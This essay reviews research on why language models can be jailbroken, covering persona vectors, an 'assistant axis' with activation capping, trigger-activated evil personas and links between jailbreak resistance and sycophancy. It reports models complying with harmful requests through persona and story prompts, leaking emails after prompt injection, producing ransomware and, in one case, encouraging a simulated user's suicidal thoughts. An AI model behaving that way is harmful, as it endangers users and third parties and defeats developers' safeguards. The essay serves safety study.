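*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, argues that jailbreaks reveal a fault inside the model. A rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple and appears throughout the training text. Companies reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to succeed. If models absorbed human values easily, they should have absorbed this rule. A model that breaks it when a request has an unusual form has apparently learned something narrower that happened to give the right answers in training.

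The philosopher Millière (2025) gives a fuller version of this argument in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Like Wei and colleagues, Millière traces many jailbreaks to competing objectives. Con artists exploit similar conflicts in people, but people can stop and consider which norm matters more in the situation. Millière argues that existing training gives models only shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways, without that ability to deliberate, and that reasoning models haven't solved the problem.

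People who have values can still be conned, though. One reader of the online essay replied that many jailbreaks use a false story in which answering would be right. The model may then have sound moral judgment but be gullible. This explanation fits the plausible invented settings that still worked in Franco's 2026 tests. It doesn't fit jailbreaks that use nonsense text, which contains no story, or cases where the model gives the answer while acknowledging that it is harmful.

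Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that equally harmful models could differ a good deal in how they judged harmful requests. They altered the weights of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in several ways until each version complied with almost any harmful request. The versions altered by reinforcement learning still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. When the researchers had these versions reflect on safety before answering, their average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and to 2.7 for Llama.

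Versions trained to imitate harmful answers had largely lost that judgment. Reflection lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, so the contrast between the two kinds of training is much clearer in Qwen. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so these results apply to it only by analogy. But they show that a harmful answer is poor evidence that a model has lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether a judgment that doesn't govern behaviour counts as a value is partly a question of definition, which Millière avoids by defining alignment in terms of behaviour.

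### Serving the user

By one common definition, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what they want. A jailbroken chatbot that writes ransomware on request is then aligned with its user, and the conflict is between two people who want different things from the same tool. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took roughly this position in 2023, arguing that jailbreaks are themselves a way of controlling a model, so they can't be evidence that models are hard to control.

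In a reply under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the researcher Sam Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded at alignment, but said that the developer had failed at it. The developer had wanted a model that would never say certain things, whatever anyone typed, and a little adversarial pressure defeated that aim. Both sides accept the same facts, but whether the model is "aligned" depends on whom it is supposed to be aligned with.

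The view that the model is faithfully serving its user is convincing when an adult wants a ruder story than the company allows. It is less convincing when someone else bears the harm. Ransomware victims have no part in the conversation, and neither did the women whose photographs users had Grok alter. The model did serve its user in such cases, but that doesn't excuse the result. A user's wishes also couldn't justify sexual images of children, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as harmful in any context.

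In other cases the user never asked for the output. A model that sends private emails to a stranger after a prompt injection has followed neither the developer nor the user. ChatGPT was not following anyone's request either when it drew violent pictures from a prompt that did not mention violence. Those failures need another explanation, and one possibility is that something has changed the character the model is playing.

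### Changes of character

A pretrained model can continue text in the voice of all kinds of people, real or fictional, and later training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. A bypass might weaken that character's refusals, or it might get the model to answer as a different character.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors in 2025 gave researchers a way to look for such a change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. Starting from a written description of a trait, software produces two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and records the model's activations for both. The persona vector is

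v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

The same kind of subtraction produced the refusal direction, and researchers can use v in the same way to strengthen or suppress the trait. They can also detect shifts in the model's character without changing the model, by measuring how far its activations lie along v.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this measurement to jailbreaks. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to have an "evil" persona. Successful jailbreaks that matched the persona moved the model's activations strongly along the evil vector, while failed direct requests barely moved them. In a second model, trained to show the persona only after a trigger, jailbreaks produced this shift only when the trigger was present. But the successful jailbreaks and failed requests differed in outcome as well as wording,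 and a harmful answer could itself move activations along the evil vector. The researchers had also trained the persona into both models, so the experiment is a weak guide to ordinary chatbots.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied models as their developers had released them. They used three open ones, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The team then computed

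assistant axis = (average activation as itself) − (average activation across the roles it fully adopted).

The axis measures how close a model is to its usual character. To test whether a model's position on it affects jailbreaks, the team used 1,100 harmful questions, each paired with an instruction to adopt a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

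Models also moved away from the assistant end even when nobody attacked them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

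Drift made harmful answers more likely, but far from certain. In another test, the model took on a role, answered a harmless question and then received a harmful one. Its position on the axis after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

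Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift by setting a minimum, τ, for the activation's component along the axis v:

new activation = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the component is already above τ, the formula changes nothing. If the component is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v (if v has length 1), which brings the component up to 5. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four ability tests, but at least a quarter of the jailbreaks would still have worked.

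These results make it likely that some bypasses work by changing the character, but probably not all do, because nonsense text and disguised requests don't obviously assign the model a role. The three models were also much less capable than the best commercial ones and didn't reason before answering. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a jailbreak's persona, invented scenario and closing instructions separately and found that the effect of each depended on the context, so even a role-play jailbreak may work because of something besides the role.

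The assistant could still be well aligned if a bypass works by getting a different character to answer. One reader of the essay on inner misalignment argued that alignment belongs to a character, and that asking whether a whole language model is aligned is a category mistake. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the characters are separable. The paper describes a model trained to have a second, "honest" persona that reviews the main persona's answers. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main persona, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. An automated tool that attacked the reviewer directly succeeded after an average of four attempts.

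The essay replies that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. A developer has to create a good character and keep it in control, and jailbreaks are strong evidence that keeping it in control is hard. A company that sells the model can't excuse the ransomware by saying it came from a character the company didn't intend to sell.

### Measuring resistance and conduct together

If jailbreaks and unprovoked bad behaviour have a common cause, such as a model keeping only weakly to the assistant character, then making the model harder to jailbreak should often improve its behaviour when no one is attacking it. If resistance to attack is a separate skill, either could improve without the other.

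*The AI Alignment Paradox* raises a third possibility, that better alignment makes a model easier to steer towards bad behaviour. The more sharply a model's activations separate good from bad, the more precisely someone with access to those activations can alter them to misalign the model. This fits Wolf and colleagues' estimate that bad behaviour was easier to single out in a safety-trained model.

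In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with how they treated users who weren't attacking them. They trained each of 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users in three settings. The model acted as a life coach, advised people who were considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking, or discussed politics. Half the users rewarded short-sighted or flattering answers. A separate judge scored how much worse the model treated those users than the others.

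The table shows how the models' scores before this training correlated with how much harmful behavior they learned. A negative number means that models with higher scores learned less. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

| Measured beforehand | Life coach | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
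| Size of the model | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

Jailbreak resistance predicted almost nothing in any setting. Resistance to sycophancy strongly predicted results in the advice setting, where the model had to infer from a message's style that the user wanted approval. Larger models did better in one setting and worse in the other two, so a good predictor in one setting can mislead in another.

This is evidence against a close link between resisting attackers and treating ordinary users well, but it isn't decisive. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The users weren't attacking the models, but the training rewarded bad conduct. The study also measured how readily each model learned to behave badly, not how it behaved on release.

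By contrast, Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests that jailbreaks and failures without an attack may be related. The same limit on the activations that reduced persona jailbreaks also improved the models' replies in conversations that had gone wrong without an attack, including the one about suicide. However, there were only a few of these conversations, and the team had used them to check its choice of settings. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also treats jailbreaks and sycophancy as one problem. It argues that the model is misled by an attacker's wording in the first case and by the user's opinion in the second, so training it to respond consistently when the wording changes should help with both.

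These findings are compatible if some kinds of jailbreak resistance carry over to ordinary conduct and others don't. Training a model to keep its usual character might help with both, while training it to refuse a list of known disguises for forbidden requests might help only against those disguises. A developer could test this by training copies of one model in each of these ways and comparing how the copies treat users who ask for nothing forbidden.
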